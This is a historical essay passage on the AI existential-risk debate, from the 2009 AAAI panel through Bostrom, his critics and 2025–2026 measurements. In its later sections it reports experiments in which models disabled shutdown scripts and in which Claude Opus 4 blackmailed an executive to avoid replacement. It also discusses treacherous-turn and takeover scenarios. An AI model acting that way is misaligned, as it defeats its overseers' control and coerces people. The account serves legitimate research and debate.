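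Shane Legg started from a similar position but drew the opposite conclusion. He completed his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Hutter in 2008, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch awarded him a $10,000 prize. Although he shared much of the Institute's concern, in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, a London company that set out to build general AI through machine learning, which was the kind of work the Institute feared.

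In a written interview for the website LessWrong in 2011, Legg gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. Asked how likely it was that badly designed AI would cause human extinction within a year of reaching human level, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Legg thought there was too little awareness of the danger, though he was unsure that more would help. He said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might be panicking in secret, which could start an arms race.

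## Safety and ethics work inside AI, and the AAAI panel, 1994–2010

While Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making the case for existential risk, some mainstream researchers were working on how to stop programs from doing harm. They wrote about programs that managed disk space, rovers on other planets and systems that advised nurses, rather than starting from superintelligence. They worried that a system like these might carry out an order in a way its owner would regret.

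Weld and Etzioni (1994), computer scientists at the University of Washington, imagined a user who tells a "softbot", or software robot, to get disk use below 90 percent. The softbot succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files. Like Wiener's bottle factory, it does exactly what its owner asked and destroys something he took for granted. Their paper for AAAI's 1994 conference, *The First Law of Robotics*, takes its title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni thought society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe, and they described their paper as "a call to arms".

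### Conditions that a planner must respect

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. Weld and Etzioni gave theirs two kinds of condition to respect along the way:

- *dont-disturb*: no action in the plan may make the condition false, even if that means refusing the user's order.
- *restore*: the plan may make the condition false for a while but should make it true again by the end, unless the order itself rules that out.

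More exactly, let *W*₀ be the situation at the start and *W*₁, *W*₂, …, *W*ₙ the situations after each of the plan's *n* actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if every instance of *C* that is true in *W*₀ is true in all the later situations. It satisfies restore(*C*) if every such instance is true in *W*ₙ, even if it was false in between.

In the disk example, the dont-disturb condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Suppose the disk is 93 percent full and a file called paper.tex, which has no copy on tape, takes up 5 percent. Deleting it would bring the disk down to 88 percent, but it would also make the condition false. Before adding the deletion to its plan, the planner has to find a repair. There are four:

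1. Disavow: ignore the problem if the harmful effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
2. Confront: if the action does harm only in certain circumstances, make sure those circumstances don't arise. This fails too, because deleting a file always removes it.
3. Evade: make the other half of the condition true. Here the planner can copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
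4. Refuse: drop the deletion and look for another way to free up space.

The planner therefore copies the file to tape and then deletes it. Without a tape drive, it would have to find something else to delete, or refuse the order if there was nothing else. The restore condition is for less important matters. For example, a softbot that uncompresses old mail files to search for a message should compress them again afterwards, but it should still do the search if it can't.

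A dont-disturb condition forbids only new damage. If a private file is already readable by everyone when the softbot starts, the softbot need not fix it. One advantage is that the conditions can never contradict one another, since a softbot that does nothing satisfies all of them. They also leave out the part of Asimov's law about inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered adding it, but expected users to find a watchful program extremely annoying. Such a program might also spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

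They also considered giving the softbot a utility function, the kind of goal Omohundro later assumed, but decided against it mainly because it would require too much computation. A program searching for the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas theirs could stop at the first acceptable one. This choice happens to avoid part of the danger in Bostrom's paperclip example, which comes from giving a machine a goal that making more paperclips always serves better.

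The method has two serious limits. It assumes that the softbot knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. Weld and Etzioni listed these assumptions and asked how to weaken them. The method also protects only what somebody has thought to write down. A softbot that emptied paper.tex instead of deleting it would satisfy the condition above, because the file would still exist.

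### Checking an agent again after it learns

Weld and Etzioni's planner did not learn. Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory worked on the harder case in which an agent changes its own plan after its designers have approved it. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), she presented her work as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Pynadath and Tambe also responded to it in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2002).

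Gordon was concerned partly because of an accident in New York in 1991. Local utilities were short of power, so AT&T connected its own generators to the grid. An overload followed, AT&T lost power, and the failure spread through its telephone network until air travel stopped across the country. People had made that change by hand, but she expected software agents to make such changes more and more often.

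Her agents' plans consist of a finite number of states, with rules for moving between them. A technique called model checking searches every state that the plan can reach and either confirms that a required property holds or produces a counterexample. In her main example, a far rover collects samples on another planet and hands them to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander. The designers want two properties:

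- The second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth.
- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

The two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible combinations. Even so, Gordon remarked that most readers would struggle to tell by looking whether the properties hold, though the model checker confirmed that they do. The number grows very quickly as agents are added, and twenty agents with three states each would have about 3.5 billion combinations.

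That matters because an agent that learns in the field may have little time to check itself. Gordon's best result was that some kinds of learning need no new check. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander might delete "transmit" from its list of actions. A property holds if it is true of every sequence of actions the plan allows. The deletion only removes sequences, so any property that held before still holds. Other changes add sequences, which may break a property. For these, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only the affected part of the plan. One was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

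Gordon's proof is a modest counterexample to the claim that nobody can do useful safety work before the systems exist. It was valid for rovers that nobody had built, but it depends on the agent having a small, explicit plan. The neural networks of the 2010s store what they learn in millions of numbers and have no comparable chart of states to search.

Someone also has to turn a general aim into a property that a program can check. Gordon considered Asimov's law far too vague and suggested rules such as "Never delete a user's file". Such a property can fail to capture the aim. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a specialist in rescue robots recalled a researcher who told the press that his robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it actually avoided sources of heat.

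### Machine ethics

From 2004, a small group of computer scientists and philosophers tried to build programs that reason about right and wrong. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped found this field, called "machine ethics", and AAAI held a symposium on it in 2005.

MedEthEx, one of the Andersons' programs, dealt with whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scored both options on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. It then searched for a rule that matched ethicists' verdicts in a few sample cases. It found that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or give up a large benefit. In one case, a patient has an irrational fear of medicines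 and refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, so the health worker should try again.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed an "ethical governor" to stop military robots from carrying out any attack that broke the laws of war. In Scientific American, the Andersons argued that if machines need ethical principles, the first question is which ones.

That question overlaps with Yudkowsky's about what goal to give a superintelligence, but machine ethics researchers could start with much easier cases. MedEthEx only has to be right about one kind of decision, on which ethicists already agree, and a nurse can ignore its advice. It has no way to resist correction, and no goal that resisting would serve. The research therefore offered ideas about how to specify a goal, but little about how to control a machine given the wrong one.

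### Why AAAI convened a panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In the New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that AAAI would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, because so many people were enthusiastic or worried about intelligent machines. He thought that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

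The panel's official task was more neutral than this remark. According to AAAI, the members were to review concerns about losing control of intelligent machines, and to separate "the myths and potential realities". The instructions named Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. The panel was also to consider whether researchers needed guidelines, or policies to limit what autonomous systems do.

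Besides its two chairs, the panel had 23 members. David McAllester, Milind Tambe and David Waltz each led a subgroup, and Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Edwina Rissland later helped present the panel's work. The others were Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Andrew Ng, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. All 25 were prominent in the field, in areas ranging from machine learning and robotics to AI and law. Etzioni, Tambe and Spears (who had earlier published as Diana Gordon) had worked on Asimov's First Law.

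Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro were not on the panel. The philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book on machine ethics came out that year, pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended either.

The members worked in three subgroups:

| Subgroup | Chair | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control and guidelines | David McAllester | Intelligence explosion, singularity, loss of control, rules for autonomous systems |
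| Potentially disruptive advances | Milind Tambe | Privacy, criminal uses of AI, cooperation between people and machines |
| Ethical and legal challenges | David Waltz | Liability for a machine's decisions, weapons, machines that appear to have feelings |

After several months of emails and telephone calls, the members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, but AAAI's dated group photograph, which shows 19 of the 25 members, is probably better evidence. The location alluded to the biologists' meeting of 1975, though the chairs were careful to limit the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, because their field was moving very fast, whereas AI researchers openly described their progress as somewhat disappointing.

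### What the chairs reported

Six members presented the panel's work on 15 July 2009 in a one-hour conference session, described in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They thought the public, science fiction writers and futurists paid too much attention to radical outcomes and too little to ordinary opportunities and problems.

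The discussion of control led to three recommendations. Members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable because it would reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. The subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

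The recommendation on verification was the most concrete and was consistent with Gordon's work. Researchers could support it without believing that machines would ever threaten humanity, because unpredictable behavior causes problems even in systems that pose no such threat.

The report's weakness is that Horvitz and Selman never explained why scientists were comfortable. They stated what the members concluded about the intelligence explosion and the loss of control, but gave no argument for either conclusion. Their remark about the field's disappointing pace comes closest to one. Campbell (2009) gave a somewhat better reason in *Smart machines*, a report for *New Scientist*, writing that most members doubted an explosion would happen in the foreseeable future because no existing project could lead to a machine that improves itself.

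These are good reasons to think that an intelligence explosion was not close in 2009, but they do not show that one would be unlikely once somebody built a machine as capable as a person. According to Campbell, the panel members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, and they estimated that it might arrive in anywhere from 20 to 1,000 years. If it was 20 years away, the lack of a suitable project in 2009 was not very reassuring, especially for a panel whose subject was the long term.

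The scepticism about losing control had even less support. Horvitz and Selman gave Ray Kurzweil's hopes for a singularity and the robot uprisings of novels and films as examples of radical views. They did not mention Omohundro's paper from the previous year, in which a chess-playing machine causes harm without any wish to rebel. Panel members may have discussed the argument that a machine's goals will be wrong by default, but the report contains no reply to it.

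The panel's recommendations also conflicted somewhat. Horvitz and Selman wrote that technical work on the intelligence explosion would probably help researchers understand how likely it was. If researchers still needed that work, it was early to assure the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. The panel's best defence is that experts can often dismiss a vague prediction before anyone has made it precise. But a precise version of Good's idea would have to specify how fast each machine improves on the last, and that rate could completely change the conclusion.

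The members were less united than the word "overall" might suggest. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, expected a singularity. In a blog post, *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) recounted a conversation in which McAllester described an "AI Chain Reaction", where a computer repeatedly turns itself into a better one. McAllester would not commit to a date, but thought it could happen within a couple of decades and definitely would happen eventually. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people think in ways that no computer can. This account is second-hand, and McAllester may have expected a chain reaction without expecting it to be dangerous. Still, the chairs published no vote or minority opinion, so a reader of the report could not know that the head of the relevant subgroup rejected one of its main conclusions.

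The panel's purpose may partly explain why the argument is missing. Two of its members, Grosz and Stone, later described it in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) as intended largely for reflection within the field. Researchers who mostly agree have little need to explain their reasons to one another, but the outsiders they hoped to reassure would have needed to hear them.

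### The final report

The AAAI panel's final report almost certainly never appeared, so four short paragraphs on control from an interim report became the field's official answer to the argument for existential risk. Horvitz and Selman wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in August 2009 that the final report had not yet come out, and that sentence was still there when *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the text in 2012. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) looks back on the panel without mentioning a final report and lists the loss of control as a subject for further study. In 2018, Grosz and Stone referred readers to AAAI's web page for the panel's findings. In 2026 that page still offered only the chairs' report and the slides from the July 2009 session.

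### How people reacted

The panel's first attempt at reassuring the public went badly. The New York Times put the story on its front page and described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI. A photograph of a robot that could plug itself in carried the caption "Servant now, master later?" Further down, the article reported that the panel's members generally discounted the idea of highly centralised superintelligence and were more worried about crime, lost jobs and robots that kill. Fortnow thought the article read like bad science fiction. The Week's round-up of comment, *When robots outsmart us*, included a blogger who listed some frightening recent inventions and concluded that it was no wonder AAAI was worried.

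Campbell's article was closer to what the members had said. Dietterich told him that the singularity was perhaps not the biggest worry, and members gave the example of a virus that could monitor a smartphone and then impersonate its owner. Mitchell had gone into the meeting thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He told the New York Times that he came out wanting to speak up, mainly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

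Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the panel's reassurance. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the writer Jaron Lanier, and argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He partly accepted the panel's view of control, allowing that people might not lose control of the machines, but he was more afraid of what the people in control would do, such as using robot armies to support a dictatorship. He also feared that the rich would buy themselves greater intelligence and use it to become richer.

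The 2012 reprint included two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher at the University of Tennessee, put the panel's scepticism down to disappointment that the field had gone so long without a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon from methods inspired by the brain, such as deep learning. Dismissing the possibility of human-level machines, he wrote, could turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Deep learning was a good example, because it began its rapid advance that same year. This shows that a field's recent pace may be a poor guide to its next few years, though it doesn't show that the panel was wrong about an intelligence explosion.

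Vinge's reply was much milder, although the panel had doubted the singularity, the idea he was best known for. He agreed with the members that better tools for collaboration were important, and he considered them the best way to secure a good outcome. He added that talk about the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster, and that most people who joined in would do so "for happy reasons".

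### The standard textbook

A few months after the panel's report, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Neither had been on the panel. Norvig was a director of research at Google. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used the book.

The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, from 1995, ended with a short section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalled that the section raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusions. The second edition, in 2003, added a section of about four pages on the ethics and risks of AI to the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*. That chapter began with the older dispute over whether machines could act intelligently, including a philosopher's advice to spend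 AI research money on something else.

In the third edition, Russell and Norvig gave one or two paragraphs each to five risks, including unemployment, harmful uses and the loss of accountability. They spent three and a half pages on a sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race. They described three ways an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. It might misjudge a situation, as when a missile defence system mistakes something harmless for an attack. Its designers might give it the wrong utility function. Its learning might also lead to behaviour that nobody intended.

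Russell and Norvig's example of a wrong utility function was a machine told to minimise human suffering. People always find some way to suffer, so the machine's best option is to kill everyone. They also warned against fixing a machine's values permanently, since a powerful machine built with the morals of 1800 would now be fighting to bring back slavery. They cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro, whose work had come out the year before the panel met.

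Russell and Norvig were as doubtful as the panel about a singularity, but they gave a reason. They wrote that every earlier technology had followed an S-shaped curve, with rapid growth that eventually tapered off. This was an argument against the premise about speed, and they did not treat it as an answer to the premise about goals. Chapter 26 of their 27-chapter textbook contained both a case against the intelligence explosion and a case for worrying about a capable machine's goals.

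## The public dispute among researchers, 2014–2016

In May 2014, Stuart Russell brought the textbook's warning to newspaper readers in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used the release of a Hollywood film to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They pointed out that no physical law stops particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and they repeated Good's argument about machines that improve their own design. Their main complaint was that people were neglecting the issue. They wrote that people were treating AI more or less as if an alien civilisation had said it would arrive in a few decades and they had replied only that they would leave the lights on.

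The point about physics shows only that such machines are possible. The comparison with aliens also assumes that the machines will arrive at a particular time and that people will have no say in their design.

### What "Superintelligence" added

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in July 2014 and became a bestseller. One chapter restates the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence from his 2012 paper. The book's main additions were arguments about how quickly an AI might become superintelligent, how much power it might gain, and how people might control it.

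On speed, Bostrom proposed a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into the design, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The relation fits the model used above for Good's explosion, in which ability *I* grows at the rate *I*^*p*. If the machine does all its own design work, effort is proportional to *I*. In that case, *p* is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant, 2 if it halves whenever ability doubles, and 0.5 if it grows with the square root of ability. Bostrom argued, without measurements, that recalcitrance might well be low around human level and that a takeoff, if one occurred, would probably be explosive.

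The speed of takeoff mattered to Bostrom because a fast one could give a single project what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. Rivals could catch up if the change took decades, as Robin Hanson expected, but not if it took days. *Superintelligence* therefore depended on a fast takeoff more heavily than the basic argument does, and several critics attacked it on that point.

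Much of the rest of the book is about control. Bostrom sorted the proposed safeguards into those that limit what a machine can do, such as confining it, and those that shape its goals, and he described how each could fail. A machine told to make people smile, for instance, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. He also gave the name "treacherous turn" to a danger he had described in 2012, that a machine with a bad goal will cooperate until it is strong enough to stop cooperating.

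Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He meant that developers might fail to control AI, and he compared them to the man in the story who is sure that his holy water will work. But demons are also malicious, so the image made it easy for critics to respond to the claim that AI would be malicious, which Bostrom had not made.

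In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier criticised the idea of a machine takeover on the website Edge. The site's editor named Bostrom's book, Musk and Hawking as the background and invited other scientists to comment. MIRI complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some of the participants had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book.

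### Whether it was too early

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that deep learning could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but did not know what a cat is or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

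Brooks did not expect faster computers to close this gap. He compared the problem to flight. People had been flying for more than a century before anyone got a winged machine to land on a branch as birds do, and that took a mathematical understanding of how wings stall. He wanted to see a simulated worm brain produce all of a worm's behaviour before he would take the simulation of human brains seriously. He thought that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might produce AI with the intentions of a lizard.

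Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI. It found that experts had predicted no differently from anyone else, and that people tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the prediction. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing, but his own forecast of "centuries" was also a guess. The study supports uncertainty about the date rather than a late date.

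Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel and by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the most quoted version of the objection in March 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng and Brooks were disputing only when AI would become as capable as the argument assumes. Even if they were right that the danger is distant, a machine built in 2300 with the wrong goal would be just as hard to stop as one built sooner.

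Russell replied to Brooks in a comment on Edge titled "Of Myths and Moonshine". He recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and that the next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction while crossing a London street. Russell concluded that an expert's denial may be followed within hours by the idea that refutes it.

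The story is true but selective, because plenty of technologies that experts doubted never arrived. It also ends when Szilard had the idea, and he did not demonstrate neutron-induced fission of uranium until March 1939, five and a half years later. Still, Russell was not predicting a date. He wrote that the case for concern needed only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", and an expert's confident denial is weak evidence against such a possibility.

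Russell answered Ng later, in *Human Compatible*. He pointed out that nobody was preparing to send billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without working out what people would breathe there. This is a good reply, but Ng could still have said that nobody knew enough about the spacecraft to design the air supply.

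Recent measurements are directly relevant to the date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May 2026 the best models had reached 16 hours, above which METR considers its estimates unreliable.

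These numbers are easy to overinterpret, because a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the 16-hour tasks, and most of the tasks are self-contained pieces of software work with a clear test of success. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in developers' own reports, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem but rarely solve complex debugging problems. These results don't show when human-level AI will arrive, but they make a forecast of centuries very hard to defend and Ng's comparison much less convincing. Brooks had also written that nobody was really trying to connect a general understanding of the world to a robot. Google DeepMind did a version of this in 2023 with RT-2, which used a model trained on text and images from the web to control a robot arm.

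### Whether machines would want power

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, thought people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with human nature. In a Quora question-and-answer session in July 2016, he wrote that people turn violent when threatened, feel jealous and want resources for themselves because evolution built these behaviours into them for survival. He argued that intelligent machines would behave this way only if somebody built them to, and he saw no reason why anyone would.

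Brooks had made the related point that a malevolent machine would need intentions and an understanding of people. His example was the Roomba, which cleans a floor on its own but does not know that humans exist and treats a person like any other obstacle. He meant this to be reassuring, but the Roomba is harmless because it is weak, and Bostrom feared a much more powerful machine that would also treat people as obstacles.

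LeCun attacked the premise about correction, since a machine that does not care whether it survives has no reason to resist its operators. If he was right, the risk would be low whenever such machines arrived, which makes his objection more ambitious than Ng's. On Edge, Russell had already repeated Omohundro's answer that a capable machine would seek survival and resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". To reject that answer, LeCun would have needed to show that designers can give a machine a task without giving it a reason to stay switched on. Designers sometimes can, as the arithmetic of the off switch showed, but only with some care.

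LeCun also argued that if someone built a dangerous general AI, others could build a narrower one solely to destroy it. With equal computing power, he argued, the narrower AI would win, just as a virus can kill a more intelligent human. This assumes that people would notice the danger in time and that the first machine would not already have gathered more computers than the second. The comparison with viruses can also count against his argument, because viruses kill many people but have not stopped humans from dominating the planet.

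Experiments on shutdown began to supply evidence in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported one set in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave each model simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the machine down. Some models rewrote or disabled the script and carried on. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. In some later versions, one model sabotaged the script up to 97 percent of the time.

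Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that self-preservation explained this. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they pointed out that the models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested, including o3, stopped resisting. Palisade then clarified its own instructions and reported that most models resisted less, but that a few, including o3 and Grok 4, still sometimes interfered.

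These results give LeCun's critics little support, because the models were solving toy problems and a clearer instruction prevented most of the interference. But they don't fit his account well either. Nobody had built fear or jealousy into o3, yet it disabled the shutdown script, either because it gave the wrong instruction priority or because its training had rewarded finishing tasks. Both explanations are closer to Russell's argument than to a survival instinct. The experiments cannot show how a much more capable system would behave if it had a strong reason to continue and understood what the switch was for.

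### Whether self-improvement would run out

Toby Walsh, who disputed only the premise about speed, had several reasons besides diminishing returns to doubt that a machine's intelligence would run away.

One argument, which he adapted from Vernor Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that a machine may develop better ways of representing a problem, which would improve the quality of its thinking as well as the speed. The example is also weak because the dog starts with too little ability. A machine already as capable as a good researcher would get a great deal done if it ran a thousand times faster, even without any new kind of thought.

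Walsh also doubted that human intelligence is a special threshold. Copernicus and Darwin had shown people that they were less special than they believed, and he expected AI to do the same. The usual answer is that human researchers design AI, so a machine at their level could take over the designing. Walsh replied that this assumes what it needs to prove, because people may not be clever enough to design a machine that starts an intelligence explosion, and he was right that nobody had shown they were.

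His argument from computational complexity concerns problems that become harder much faster than computers improve. For example, a program that searches every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices has to check 2^*n* combinations. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This limits all machines, but it limits people too, and like Hutter's maximum score, it leaves room for machines much better than we are.

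Another of Walsh's arguments, which he considered one of the strongest, was that getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving, and that Chalmers and others had moved too easily from the first to the second. By 2016 deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but none of the resulting systems had improved the underlying method. People had made every improvement to deep learning, slowly and with effort. He added that humans also have trouble improving their own intelligence, since average performance on IQ tests had risen only slowly over a century.

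That was a fair description of 2016, but it no longer holds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic, which compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. The models it released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and people still directed the work, but AI systems were by then contributing to the research that improves them.

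The question then becomes how much they contribute, and Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate it. They asked when progress in AI would speed up by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or computers. In the model of Good's explosion, this happens when *p* is greater than 1. They broke the condition down into three quantities that somebody could in principle measure:

1. The return on research, or how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1.
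2. The gain in capability from better algorithms, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points.
3. The gain in research effort from each extra point. Call this *r*.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three is greater than 1:

1 × 6.5 × *r* > 1, so *r* > 0.15

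Each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not clearly benefit engineers, with models about 16 points higher, which engineers at Anthropic said made them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so the gain is about 9 percent per point. On these numbers the loop is too weak to sustain itself, since that would require a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. They also think the reported fourfold gain is too high.

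However, the result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still triples, the first quantity rises from 1 to ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold for *r* falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. They also expect *r* to rise as models improve, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

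Cunningham and colleagues also take Walsh's worry seriously. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves, so efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Walsh's example of diminishing returns has the same limit, though he derives it differently. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary burst of improvement like this a "growth spurt". Shortages of computing power or data could also end one.

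Ten years later, the evidence neither confirms nor refutes Walsh's doubt, but researchers now mostly argue about the size of *r* rather than the word "unquestionably". Even if Walsh were completely right, that would not make the risk low or distant, because the argument depends least on the premise about speed.

### Whether human values and ordinary engineering would be enough

Ernest Davis of New York University, who worked on giving computers common sense, reviewed Bostrom's book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. His review, "Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence", mattered partly because it answered the argument in detail in one of the field's main journals. The AAAI panel's report had not given a detailed answer.

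Davis objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit, and assumed that a great deal of intelligence brings almost unlimited power. Bostrom considered it fairly easy to build a superhuman intelligence and extremely hard to give it a sense of right and wrong, but Davis thought the second task was the easier one. He suggested choosing a number of admirable people who are dead, having the machine study what they wrote, and telling it to do nothing that they would seriously object to. The people should be dead so that the machine cannot manipulate their opinions. Davis did not offer this as a theory of ethics, but he thought it was good enough to stop a machine from killing or enslaving everyone.

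The proposal is more sensible than it may sound, because it requires only a minimum standard and not a full account of what is good, which most earlier attempts had failed at. It challenges the premise about goals and, if it worked, would make the risk low. But Gandhi left no opinion on most of what a superintelligence might do, so the machine would have to extrapolate his views and could misread them, even though it could not manipulate him now that he is dead.

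Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied differently in "Davis on AI Capability and Motivation" (2015), arguing that a machine could understand what people value without being motivated by it. It could predict exactly what Gandhi would object to and do it anyway. Davis's method therefore needs a way to make the instruction itself control what the machine does, which Bostrom had considered the hard part of the problem.

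Davis has turned out to be largely right that a machine can learn what people think is wrong. The language models of the 2020s learned from human writing, much as he proposed, and they describe ordinary moral opinion well. Whether they will act accordingly is less certain. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email account. In one version, a model discovered that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, and some models noted that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. The experiment was contrived, since it left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case in real use. But it gives some support to Bensinger's distinction.

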